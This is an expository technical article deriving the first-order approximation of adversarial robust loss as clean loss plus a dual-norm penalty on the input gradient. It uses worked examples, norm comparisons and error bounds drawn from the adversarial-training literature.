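# The worst-case loss as clean loss plus a dual-norm penalty on the input gradient

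## What are the robust loss, the input gradient and the dual norm?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard demonstrations use image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and shifted each of the numbers that encode it up or down by 0.007. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, then one of the best image-recognition networks. The shift was about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, which is too small for people to see.

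Nobody knows an efficient general way to compute exactly how much such an alteration can increase a deep network's loss. But the worst loss it can cause is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Researchers use this approximation to explain why adversarial examples exist and to train models that resist them.

### Loss, perturbation and budget

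A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers (for an image, the pixel values), and returns a probability for each possible label. Its weights, written $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. The loss $L$ is a single number computed from the probabilities and the correct label $y$, and it is low when the model is right and confident. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. The clean loss is the loss on the unaltered input.

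An adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, also a list of $d$ numbers, and the model receives $x+\delta$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size $\delta$ may have in a chosen norm, which is a way of measuring a vector's length. In the most common version, no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate this rule by the precision of the data, arguing that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier's output should not depend on differences that small. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) include other possible rules, such as allowing small rotations or displaced pixels. These changes can look harmless to a person and still be large in any of the usual norms.

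The robust loss is the highest loss the adversary can reach within the budget:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta).$$

It can never be lower than the clean loss, since the adversary may always choose $\delta = 0$.

A user of the classifier probably cares more about wrong answers than about loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, measures wrong answers directly by defining a robust risk as the probability that at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. But an answer is either right or wrong, so a small change in the input usually doesn't change this measure, and it provides no useful gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, therefore analyse a smooth loss instead, as most of this literature does. The loss is an imperfect substitute,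 since a perturbation that lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51 but leaves the answer unchanged.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average clean loss over a set of $N$ examples. Robust training puts the robust loss in its place:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

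In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their account of deep-network robustness on this min-max problem, whose origins they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. The adversary performs the inner maximisation separately for each example, while the trainer performs the outer minimisation. Adversarial training alternates between finding a perturbation that raises the current model's loss and updating the weights on the perturbed input.

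The min-max form is attractive because it covers every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the robust cross-entropy loss at an input is below 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half the probability under every perturbation in the budget, so no allowed perturbation can change the answer. But we can only rely on this guarantee if we have found the true maximum.

### Two different gradients

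The two halves of the problem use different gradients, which are easy to confuse. A gradient is a list of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

In ordinary training the data stay fixed and the weights move, so the relevant gradient has one entry per weight. An attack reverses the roles: as Mądry and colleagues' lecture notes put it, the adversary treats the weights as fixed and optimises over the input. The input gradient,

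$$g = \nabla_x L(x),$$

has one entry per input coordinate, $d$ in all. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes weight gradients during training, computes this one too.

For example, suppose a model has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and receives the input $x = (1, 3)$. Its output is the inner product $w \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is $2 - 3 = -1$. If the correct output is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is $-1$ and the clean loss is 0.5. The weight gradient is the error times the input, $(-1, -3)$, and the input gradient is the error times the weights, $(-2, 1)$. Training moves the weights against the weight gradient to reduce the loss, while an adversary increases the loss by moving $x$ along the input gradient, or in another direction that has a positive inner product with it.

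Two common attacks use the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes $g$ once and moves each input coordinate by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $g$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

### Why the inner maximum is hard to compute

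A deep network's loss generally has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Climbing from $x$ leads to one of them, but not necessarily the highest.

Finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$ for an incoming value $z$. NP-hard means that no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, unless P = NP. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves the hardness result in an appendix and credits it mainly to earlier work by Katz and colleagues.

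*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a simple network that shows why exactly maximising a ReLU network over a box is hard. Each node $i$ of an arbitrary graph has an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The network outputs the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ over all edges, using a single hidden layer with two ReLUs per edge. With the other inputs fixed, this sum is convex in each $x_i$, so it is at least as large at one of the two extremes as anywhere between them. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. Finding such a maximum means sorting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the max-cut problem, a classic NP-hard problem. A method that could exactly maximise every ReLU network with one hidden layer over a box would therefore also solve max-cut.

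Approximating the size of the smallest successful perturbation is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate this size, measured in the L1 norm defined below, to within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ for a network of $n$ neurons. The hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights either. Soltanalian proves, under a standard complexity assumption, that adding random noise to the weights does not make exact verification efficient for every network. These results concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones.

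Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks, starting from 100,000 random points for each test image they examined. The runs ended at many peaks of the loss that were far apart but very similar in height. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on input gradients will do much better than PGD. The similar heights are decent evidence for this, though they acknowledge that every run could have missed an isolated, much higher peak. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the robust loss.

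Searching for the worst-case perturbation also adds computation to training. If each attack takes $n_1$ gradient steps and training takes $n_2$ weight updates, the total work grows like $n_1 n_2$, according to *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020). With ten-step PGD, every weight update needs about eleven gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that in practice people cut the inner search short, but warns that a badly suboptimal perturbation can send the weight update in a misleading direction. Estimating the maximum from a single input gradient would avoid the search.

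### The first-order expansion

Such an estimate comes from replacing the loss near $x$ with something simpler. With a single variable, take $f(x) = x^2$ near $x = 3$, where its value is 9 and its slope is 6. The first-order Taylor expansion swaps the curve for its tangent line:

$$f(3+\delta) \approx 9 + 6\delta.$$

A step of 0.1 gives 9.6 on the line and 9.61 on the curve, and a step of 1 gives 15 on the line and 16 on the curve. The gap is the remainder, which for this function is exactly $\delta^2$. Making the step ten times smaller makes the remainder a hundred times smaller but the linear term $6\delta$ only ten times smaller, so for small enough steps the line accounts for nearly all of the change.

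With many variables the gradient takes the place of the slope, and an inner product takes the place of ordinary multiplication:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

In the two-input model above, the perturbation $\delta = (-0.1, 0.1)$ gives $g \cdot \delta = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so the expansion predicts a loss of 0.8. The true loss is 0.845.

How small a step has to be depends on the curvature of the loss, which the gradient does not measure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the expansion becomes exact only for infinitesimal perturbations and that at a finite budget the neglected terms may even dominate. The expansion makes the adversary's problem much easier, because the adversary only has to maximise $g \cdot \delta$ instead of a function with many peaks. The maximum depends on which perturbations the budget allows, and therefore on the norm.

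### Three norms

A norm assigns a length to every vector. Schmidt (2014), in *CPSC 540 Notes on Norms*, gives the requirements: only the zero vector has length zero, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by that number's absolute value, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Three norms do most of the work in this field. Here they are for the vector $(3, -4, 12)$:

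| Norm | How to compute it | Value for $(3, -4, 12)$ | What a budget in this norm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 19 | the total change over all coordinates |
| L2 | square, add, take the square root | 13 | the straight-line distance moved |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute value | 12 | the change to any single coordinate |

All three belong to one family, the Lp norms, defined for $p \ge 1$ by

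$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with L-infinity as the limit when $p$ grows without bound.

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms of a perturbation are fairly close for three numbers but far apart for an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and moving each of them by 0.007 produces a perturbation with L-infinity norm 0.007, L2 norm about 2.7 and L1 norm about 1,054. A budget of 0.007 is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified. The choice of norm also affects what an attack looks like. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, describes L-infinity as the most common choice and notes that L1 attacks tend to be sparse, changing few coordinates. In his illustration, the L-infinity alteration is hard to see, while the L1 alteration is obvious.

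### The dual norm and Hölder's inequality

The adversary's simplified problem is to make an inner product with $g$ as large as possible using a vector of limited size. Mathematicians have a name for the answer when the size limit is 1. Given any norm $\|\cdot\|$, its dual norm is

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \; g \cdot v.$$

The dual norm of $g$ is the largest inner product that $g$ can have with a vector $v$ of norm 1. For the L2 norm and $g = (3, -4, 12)$, the best $v$ is $g/13$, which has length 1 and points in the same direction as $g$. The inner product is then $169/13 = 13$, which is also the L2 norm of $g$. The same holds for every other vector, so the L2 norm is its own dual, unlike most norms.

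Since lengths scale, the definition also covers vectors longer or shorter than 1. As El Ghaoui, in *Optimization Models and Applications*, writes it, for any two vectors

$$g \cdot v \le \|g\|_* \, \|v\|.$$

Finding the dual of a particular norm could mean solving a fresh maximisation each time. For the Lp family, Hölder's inequality does it once and for all:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i v_i| \le \|g\|_q \, \|v\|_p \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

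where $1/\infty$ counts as 0. The condition pairs 2 with 2 and 1 with infinity. For instance, $v = (1, 1, 1)$ has L-infinity norm 1, and its inner product with $(3, -4, 12)$ is 11, comfortably under the bound of 19 that the L1 norm of $g$ sets. A better choice of $v$ closes the gap. For every $g$ and every such pair, some $v$ of norm 1 brings the inner product all the way up to the bound, which is why the dual of the Lp norm is exactly the Lq norm.

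## How does the worst-case loss become clean loss plus a gradient penalty?

The derivation is short, and only its first step is approximate. Take the robust loss and replace the loss near $x$ with its first-order expansion:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big[L(x) + g\cdot\delta\big].$$

The clean loss does not depend on $\delta$, so it comes out of the maximum:

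$$= L(x) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta.$$

Now write $\delta = \epsilon v$. As $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations within the budget, $v$ ranges over all vectors of norm at most 1, and the factor $\epsilon$ comes out too:

$$= L(x) + \epsilon \max_{\|v\|\le 1} g\cdot v.$$

The maximum that remains is the definition of the dual norm of $g$. Hence

$$L_{\text{rob}}(x) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_*.$$

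The same steps give the adversary's move, which is $\epsilon$ times any vector $v$ that attains the dual norm. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the formula for Lp budgets by solving the linear problem with Lagrange multipliers. Later statements, such as the lemma in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* by Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), use the dual norm directly.

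The penalty exists because the adversary knows $g$ when choosing $\delta$. If $\delta$ were random noise, with $\delta$ and $-\delta$ equally likely, the first-order term $g\cdot\delta$ would average to zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the effects of random changes to different coordinates tend to cancel, while those of adversarial changes add up.

### A worked example

A logistic classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability for the label $+1$. Its loss depends only on the margin $m$, which is the label times the score:

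$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}).$$

For $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $b = 0$, $x = (1, 1, 0)$ and the label $+1$, the score is $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$, so the margin is 1. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.731, and the clean loss is 0.3133.

The loss falls at a rate of $1/(1+e^{m}) = 0.269$ per unit of margin, and the margin changes at the rate $w$ as the input moves. The input gradient is therefore

$$g = -0.269\,w = (-0.538,\ 0.269,\ -0.134).$$

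Suppose the budget is 0.1 in the L-infinity norm. The dual norm is then L1, and $\|g\|_1 = 0.941$. The formula gives

$$0.3133 + 0.1 \times 0.941 = 0.407.$$

The perturbation that gives this number is $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$, which moves each coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign. The third coordinate of $x$ is 0, so it contributes nothing to the clean score, but it adds 0.013 to the predicted loss because the adversary can change it and its weight is nonzero.

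### Averaging over the training data

The adversary perturbs each of the $N$ training examples separately, so the formula applies to each one with its own gradient $g_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L_{\text{rob}}(x_i) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(x_i) \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|g_i\|_*.$$

The penalty is $\epsilon$ times the average of the per-example gradient norms, which can be much larger than the norm of the average gradient. Suppose two examples have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The average gradient is zero, but the penalty is $\epsilon$. An adversary who had to apply the same perturbation to both examples could not raise the average loss to first order.

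*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that if the mean dual norm of the input gradient is at most $R$, an attack within the budget $\epsilon$ raises the average loss by at most $R\epsilon$ plus a term of order $\epsilon^2$.

### How far off can the formula be?

The error depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose there is a constant $\beta$ such that, for every point $x'$ within the budget,

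$$\|\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\|_* \le \beta\,\|x'-x\|.$$

This condition measures changes in the input in the budget norm and changes in the gradient in the dual norm. A gradient that satisfies it is $\beta$-Lipschitz from the budget norm to the dual norm.

To bound the remainder, walk from $x$ to $x+\delta$ in a straight line and add up the slope along the way. Subtracting the first-order prediction leaves

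$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla L(x+t\delta) - g\big]\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

At a fraction $t$ of the way along $\delta$, the gradient has changed by at most $\beta t\|\delta\|$ in the dual norm. An inner product is at most the dual norm of one vector times the norm of the other, so the integrand is at most $\beta t\|\delta\|^2$ in absolute value. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives a remainder of at most $\beta\|\delta\|^2/2$.

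If two functions never differ by more than some amount, neither do their maxima. The bound therefore carries over to the robust loss:

$$\Big|\,L_{\text{rob}}(x) - \big(L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_*\big)\Big| \le \frac{\beta\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on selecting input features, proves this for L2 budgets. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020), a paper on optimisation algorithms, proves the upper bound for any norm.

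The earlier squared-error model, with $w=(2,-1)$ and input gradient $(-2, 1)$, shows that the bound can be tight. For an L-infinity budget, $\beta$ is $\|w\|_1^2 = 9$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula can be off by at most 0.045. The worst perturbation in this budget, $(-0.1, 0.1)$, gives a true loss of 0.845, which exceeds the predicted 0.8 by exactly 0.045.

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) gives the logistic classifier's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input as $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, $\beta = \|w\|_1^2/4 = 3.06$ is large enough in the worked example. The error is then at most 0.0153, so the robust loss must lie between 0.392 and 0.423.

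### The factor of d for L-infinity budgets

People usually describe curvature with the Euclidean constant $\beta_2$, which measures both the movement and the change in the gradient in the L2 norm. The constant for an L-infinity budget, $\beta_\infty$, can be much larger. Balles and colleagues show that

$$\beta_2 \le \beta_\infty \le d\,\beta_2.$$

The upper limit comes from two norm inequalities. The L1 norm of a vector with $d$ entries is at most $\sqrt d$ times its L2 norm, so the change in the gradient can be up to $\sqrt d$ times larger in the L1 norm than in the L2 norm. The L2 norm is at most $\sqrt d$ times the L-infinity norm, so an input that moves by 1 in the L-infinity norm can move by up to $\sqrt d$ in the L2 norm. The two factors multiply to $d$.

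How close $\beta_\infty$ gets to this limit depends on the direction in which the loss curves. Suppose the loss curves only along one unit vector $u$, with second derivative $\lambda$. Then $\beta_2 = \lambda$ and $\beta_\infty = \lambda\|u\|_1^2$. The two constants are equal if $u$ points along a single coordinate, while $\beta_\infty$ reaches $d\lambda$ if $u$ changes every coordinate by the same amount, as brightening a whole image does, because then $\|u\|_1^2 = d$. In the logistic example, the ratio $\beta_\infty/\beta_2$ is $12.25/5.25$, or about 2.3 out of a possible 3.

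The factor matters a lot for images. With 150,528 coordinates and an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the worst-case error bound is about $3.7\,\beta_2$. This bound alone guarantees an error below 0.1 only if $\beta_2$ is below 0.027. An L2 budget of 0.007 gives a bound of only $0.000025\,\beta_2$.

The penalty also grows when the budget changes from L2 to L-infinity at the same $\epsilon$, but by at most a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 388 here. So in the worst case the error bound grows faster than the penalty. The actual error for a trained network may be far smaller than this bound.

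Sharpening the guarantee is hard. Balles and colleagues note that computing the L-infinity constant is NP-hard even for a single known matrix of second derivatives. Ma and colleagues point out that maximising the expansion with the second-order term included is also NP-hard for an L-infinity budget. They instead use an upper bound, obtained by enclosing the box of allowed perturbations in an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which reintroduces the factor $d$.

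### The penalty as a slope

The result has a cleaner statement that needs no approximation sign. Fix $x$ and treat the robust loss as a function of the budget alone, $R(\epsilon)$. It starts at the clean loss, since $R(0) = L(x)$. Dividing the error bound by $\epsilon$ shows that

$$\frac{R(\epsilon) - R(0)}{\epsilon}$$

differs from $\|g\|_*$ by at most $\beta\epsilon/2$. As the budget shrinks to zero, the difference vanishes. The dual norm of the input gradient is therefore exactly the slope of the robust loss at $\epsilon = 0$ (a one-sided slope, because a budget cannot be negative).

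In the squared-error model this slope is 3. The ratio above is 3.45 at a budget of 0.1, 3.045 at 0.01 and 3.0045 at 0.001.

This version also needs weaker assumptions. It holds whenever the loss is differentiable at $x$, even if no finite $\beta$ exists nearby. However, it describes only the limit and gives no information about any particular budget.

Recent theory often relies on the slope. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study the ratio itself as a penalty, computed for the classifier's output instead of its loss and averaged over the data. As the budget goes to zero, this penalty tends to the average dual norm of the output's gradient.

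In related work, the adversary can shift the whole data distribution, up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) gives a first-order expansion of the worst-case loss under that adversary. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses such an expansion in training instead of the exact worst-case loss.

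### Convex losses

A function is convex if it never dips below any of its tangents. If the loss is convex in $x$, then for every perturbation

$$L(x+\delta) \ge L(x) + g\cdot\delta.$$

Taking the maximum of both sides over the budget gives

$$L_{\text{rob}}(x) \ge L(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_*.$$

So for a convex loss, the formula can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. The logistic loss of a linear score is convex in the input, which rules out the lower part of the range found above. The worst-case loss in the worked example therefore lies between 0.407 and 0.423, and its true value is about 0.420. With a budget of 1 instead of 0.1, the same argument gives a much wider range, from 1.25 to 2.79.

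The true maximum can be hard to find even when the loss is convex. Convexity helps with minimising, but the adversary maximises, and the worst point of a box may be any of its $2^d$ corners. Lyu and colleagues note that the exact problem is non-trivial even for linear regression.

Deep networks are generally not convex in their inputs, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case loss. For example, the one-dimensional loss $1 + x - x^2$ has slope 1 at $x = 0$, so with a budget of 0.5 the formula predicts 1.5. But the slope decreases as $x$ increases, and the loss reaches only 1.25.

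### Kinks

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient jumps. Lunk and colleagues point out that the functions they study, which include two-layer ReLU networks, are differentiable almost everywhere. A randomly drawn input almost never falls exactly on a kink, so the penalty can usually be read as a slope.

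The gradient jumps by a fixed amount across a kink, however short the step, so the $\beta$ in the error bound must grow as $x$ gets closer to a kink, and no single $\beta$ covers every input. Huang and colleagues justify their smoothness assumption by saying that layers of ReLUs and similar units have locally Lipschitz input gradients, but this is false for ReLUs at the kinks.

Suppose, for example, that near $x = 0$ the loss rises with slope 1 until $x = 0.01$ and with slope 10 after that. The formula is exact for budgets up to 0.01, but at a budget of 0.1 it predicts a rise of 0.1 when the true rise is 0.91. The smallest $\beta$ that works here is 900, which gives an error bound of 4.5, too loose to be useful. The gradient at $x = 0$ does not reveal the steeper slope. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, warn that the loss of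 a ReLU network can increase rapidly under a very small perturbation even where the local gradient is small.

Their bound does without second derivatives. They define $\omega(\epsilon)$ as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its first-order expansion, over all inputs and all perturbations of norm at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$L_{\text{rob}}(x) \le L(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_* + \omega(\epsilon).$$

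For smooth losses, $\omega$ shrinks like $\epsilon^2$. For losses with kinks, it may shrink only like $\epsilon$, because some inputs lie just short of a kink. In the example above, an input just below 0.01 gives $\omega(\epsilon) = 9\epsilon$, nine times the penalty at that point. The inequality always holds, but nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for any but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, and they accept that this turns the guarantee into a heuristic.

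A cruder bound avoids the expansion. A proof in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses the fact that a function can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest dual norm of its gradient anywhere in the $\epsilon$-ball. In the kink example, this bound is 1, just above the true rise of 0.91. However, computing it requires searching the whole ball for the steepest point, which is the kind of search the formula was meant to avoid.

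If an input lies exactly on a kink, the gradient is undefined. Software still returns a number, usually by treating the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. For example, two ReLUs can compute $|x|$. At $x=0$ such software returns a gradient of 0, so the penalty is 0, but the worst-case value rises by $\epsilon$.

### Zero gradients

When $g = 0$ at a point where the loss is differentiable, the penalty is zero and every direction is equally good to first order. The L2 attack direction $g/\|g\|_2$ becomes zero divided by zero, so implementations need a convention. Lyu and colleagues define the sign of 0 as 0, Finlay and Oberman set the direction to zero, and Huang and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator. With any of these conventions, an attack that starts at such a point does not move.

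Where the input gradient is zero, the penalty is also zero, but the worst-case loss can still exceed the clean loss by up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ if the gradient is $\beta$-Lipschitz. For example, at the minimum of $x^2/2$, the worst-case loss is $\epsilon^2/2$ higher than the clean loss.

A nearly zero gradient is the more common problem, because confident correct predictions produce one. For a logistic classifier at a margin of 10, the clean loss and the rate at which it rises as the margin falls are both 0.000045. If a perturbation lowers the margin by 15, the first-order expansion gives a loss of 0.0007, but the actual loss is 5.0 and the prediction is now wrong.

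Ma and colleagues observe that including second derivatives does not fix the estimate, since $p(1-p)$ is also close to zero when the model is confident. In this example, the second-order term raises the prediction only to about 0.006. They therefore expand the loss around a different point. To find this point, they add random noise of up to $\epsilon/2$ to each coordinate of $x$, take one signed gradient step of size $\epsilon/2$, and move the result back to within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. They then compute the derivatives there.

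## Why does an L-infinity budget give an L1 penalty?

An L-infinity budget lets the adversary move every coordinate of the input by up to $\epsilon$, and moving one coordinate does not reduce how far the others may go. The first-order change in the loss is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$g\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^d g_i\delta_i,$$

so the adversary can maximise each term separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$, which makes it $\epsilon|g_i|$. Adding up the terms gives

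$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^d \epsilon|g_i| = \epsilon\|g\|_1.$$

The maximising perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is the FGSM step.

Under an L1 budget, all coordinates share one allowance. Moving coordinate $i$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$ per unit of budget, so the adversary does best by spending everything on the coordinate with the highest rate. In symbols,

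$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i \le \max_i|g_i| \sum_i|\delta_i| \le \epsilon\|g\|_\infty,$$

and moving only the steepest coordinate attains the bound. Under an L2 budget, the inner product is $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The best $\delta$ therefore points along $g$, and the penalty is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$.

In the logistic example, the clean loss is 0.3133 and $g = (-0.538, 0.269, -0.134)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ in each norm, the predictions are:

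| Budget | Penalty norm | Best perturbation | In the example | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ($p=1$) | L-infinity | $\pm\epsilon$ on the steepest coordinate, 0 elsewhere | $(-0.1, 0, 0)$ | 0.367 |
| L2 ($p=2$) | L2 | $\epsilon g$ divided by the L2 norm of $g$ | $(-0.087, 0.044, -0.022)$ | 0.375 |
| L-infinity ($p=\infty$) | L1 | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ | 0.407 |

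### The box, the ball and the diamond

In two dimensions, the perturbations allowed by an L-infinity budget form a square, those allowed by an L2 budget form a disc, and those allowed by an L1 budget form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The points where $g\cdot\delta$ takes a given value lie on a line perpendicular to $g$. As that value increases, the line moves in the direction of $g$, and the last point of the shape it touches is the perturbation that maximizes $g\cdot\delta$.

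For $g = (2, 1)$ and a budget of 1, the largest inner product with $g$ over the L-infinity box is 3, at the corner $(1,1)$. Over the L2 disc it is about 2.24, near $(0.89, 0.45)$, and over the L1 diamond it is 2, at $(1,0)$. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the box, so for the same $\epsilon$, an L-infinity budget gives a penalty at least as large as an L2 budget does, and an L2 budget gives one at least as large as an L1 budget does.

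Because the box has a best point at a corner, the L-infinity attack needs only the signs of the gradient. For example, any $g$ with two positive entries leads to the corner $(1,1)$. The L1 attack needs only the position and sign of the gradient entry with the largest absolute value. The L2 attack needs the gradient's full direction, because every rotation of $g$ moves the best point on the disc.

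The sign step usually points away from the gradient, by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The angle between $g$ and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ is zero only if all entries of $g$ have the same absolute value. In the logistic example it is 28 degrees. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) treats this mismatch as a defect and replaces the sign vector with the gradient, rescaled to the same L2 length.

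For a single step that uses the whole budget, the sign is still the best choice to first order. A step of the same L2 length along $g$ leaves the box unless $g$ and its sign vector point in the same direction. In the logistic example, the step along $g$, shortened to fit, raises the predicted loss by 0.071, compared with 0.094 for the sign step. The rescaled gradient is easier to justify in attacks that take many small steps, because the early steps don't reach the box's boundary. Cheng and colleagues report gains of up to 27.5% for untargeted attacks on models whose gradients the attacker cannot see.

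### The general rule

A gradient whose $d$ entries are all 1 shows why the exponents must satisfy $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The best perturbation of Lp norm 1 has $d^{-1/p}$ in each entry, so its inner product with the gradient is $d^{\,1-1/p}$. The Lq norm of the gradient is $d^{1/q}$. These are equal for every $d$ only if $1/q = 1 - 1/p$.

A full proof of Hölder's inequality uses another one, Young's inequality. For $1<p<\infty$ and non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$,

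$$ab \le \frac{a^q}{q} + \frac{b^p}{p},$$

with equality when $a^q = b^p$. Set $a = |g_i|/\|g\|_q$ and $b = |\delta_i|/\|\delta\|_p$, and add up over the coordinates. The $a^q$ terms sum to 1 and so do the $b^p$ terms, so the right-hand side is $1/q + 1/p = 1$. Multiplying back gives $g\cdot\delta \le \|g\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, which is at most $\epsilon\|g\|_q$. The condition for equality then yields the best perturbation:

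$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

Lyu and colleagues write the exponent as $1/(p-1)$, which is the same number. It controls how strongly the adversary favours steep coordinates. At $p=\infty$ it is 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves equally far. At $p=2$ it is 1, so movement is proportional to the gradient. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the movement concentrates on the steepest coordinate. At $p=3$ it is 1/2, so in the logistic example the third coordinate, which has a quarter of the first one's gradient, moves half as far. The predicted loss is then 0.383.

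The rule also applies to data other than images. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, apply it to networks that take a path of prices and choose trades to offset the risk of a financial contract. They measure a perturbation by its largest change at any single date, so their perturbation also follows the sign of the gradient, and the penalty uses the gradient's L1 norm. Their general formula for the perturbation, $\mathrm{sign}(g_i)|g_i|^{q-1}$, omits the division by $\|g\|_q^{q-1}$. This makes no difference in their application, where $q=1$, but for an L2 budget the formula as printed would give the square of the gradient's norm instead of the norm.

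### Ties and zero coordinates

If $g_i = 0$, every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is equally good to first order under an L-infinity budget, so the optimal perturbations fill a whole edge or face of the box. The usual convention that the sign of 0 is 0 leaves $\delta_i$ at 0. Under an L1 budget, if several coordinates tie for the largest $|g_i|$, the adversary can divide the budget among them in any proportion. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* divides it equally. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the surface of the ball has no flat parts, so the best perturbation is unique whenever $g$ is nonzero.

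The formula that Lyu and colleagues print for the L1 case is slightly wrong. It selects the largest signed entry of the gradient instead of the entry with the largest absolute value, and always increases the corresponding input coordinate. In the logistic example, this would add 0.1 to the second coordinate and raise the predicted loss by 0.027, half the increase the adversary can get by lowering the first.

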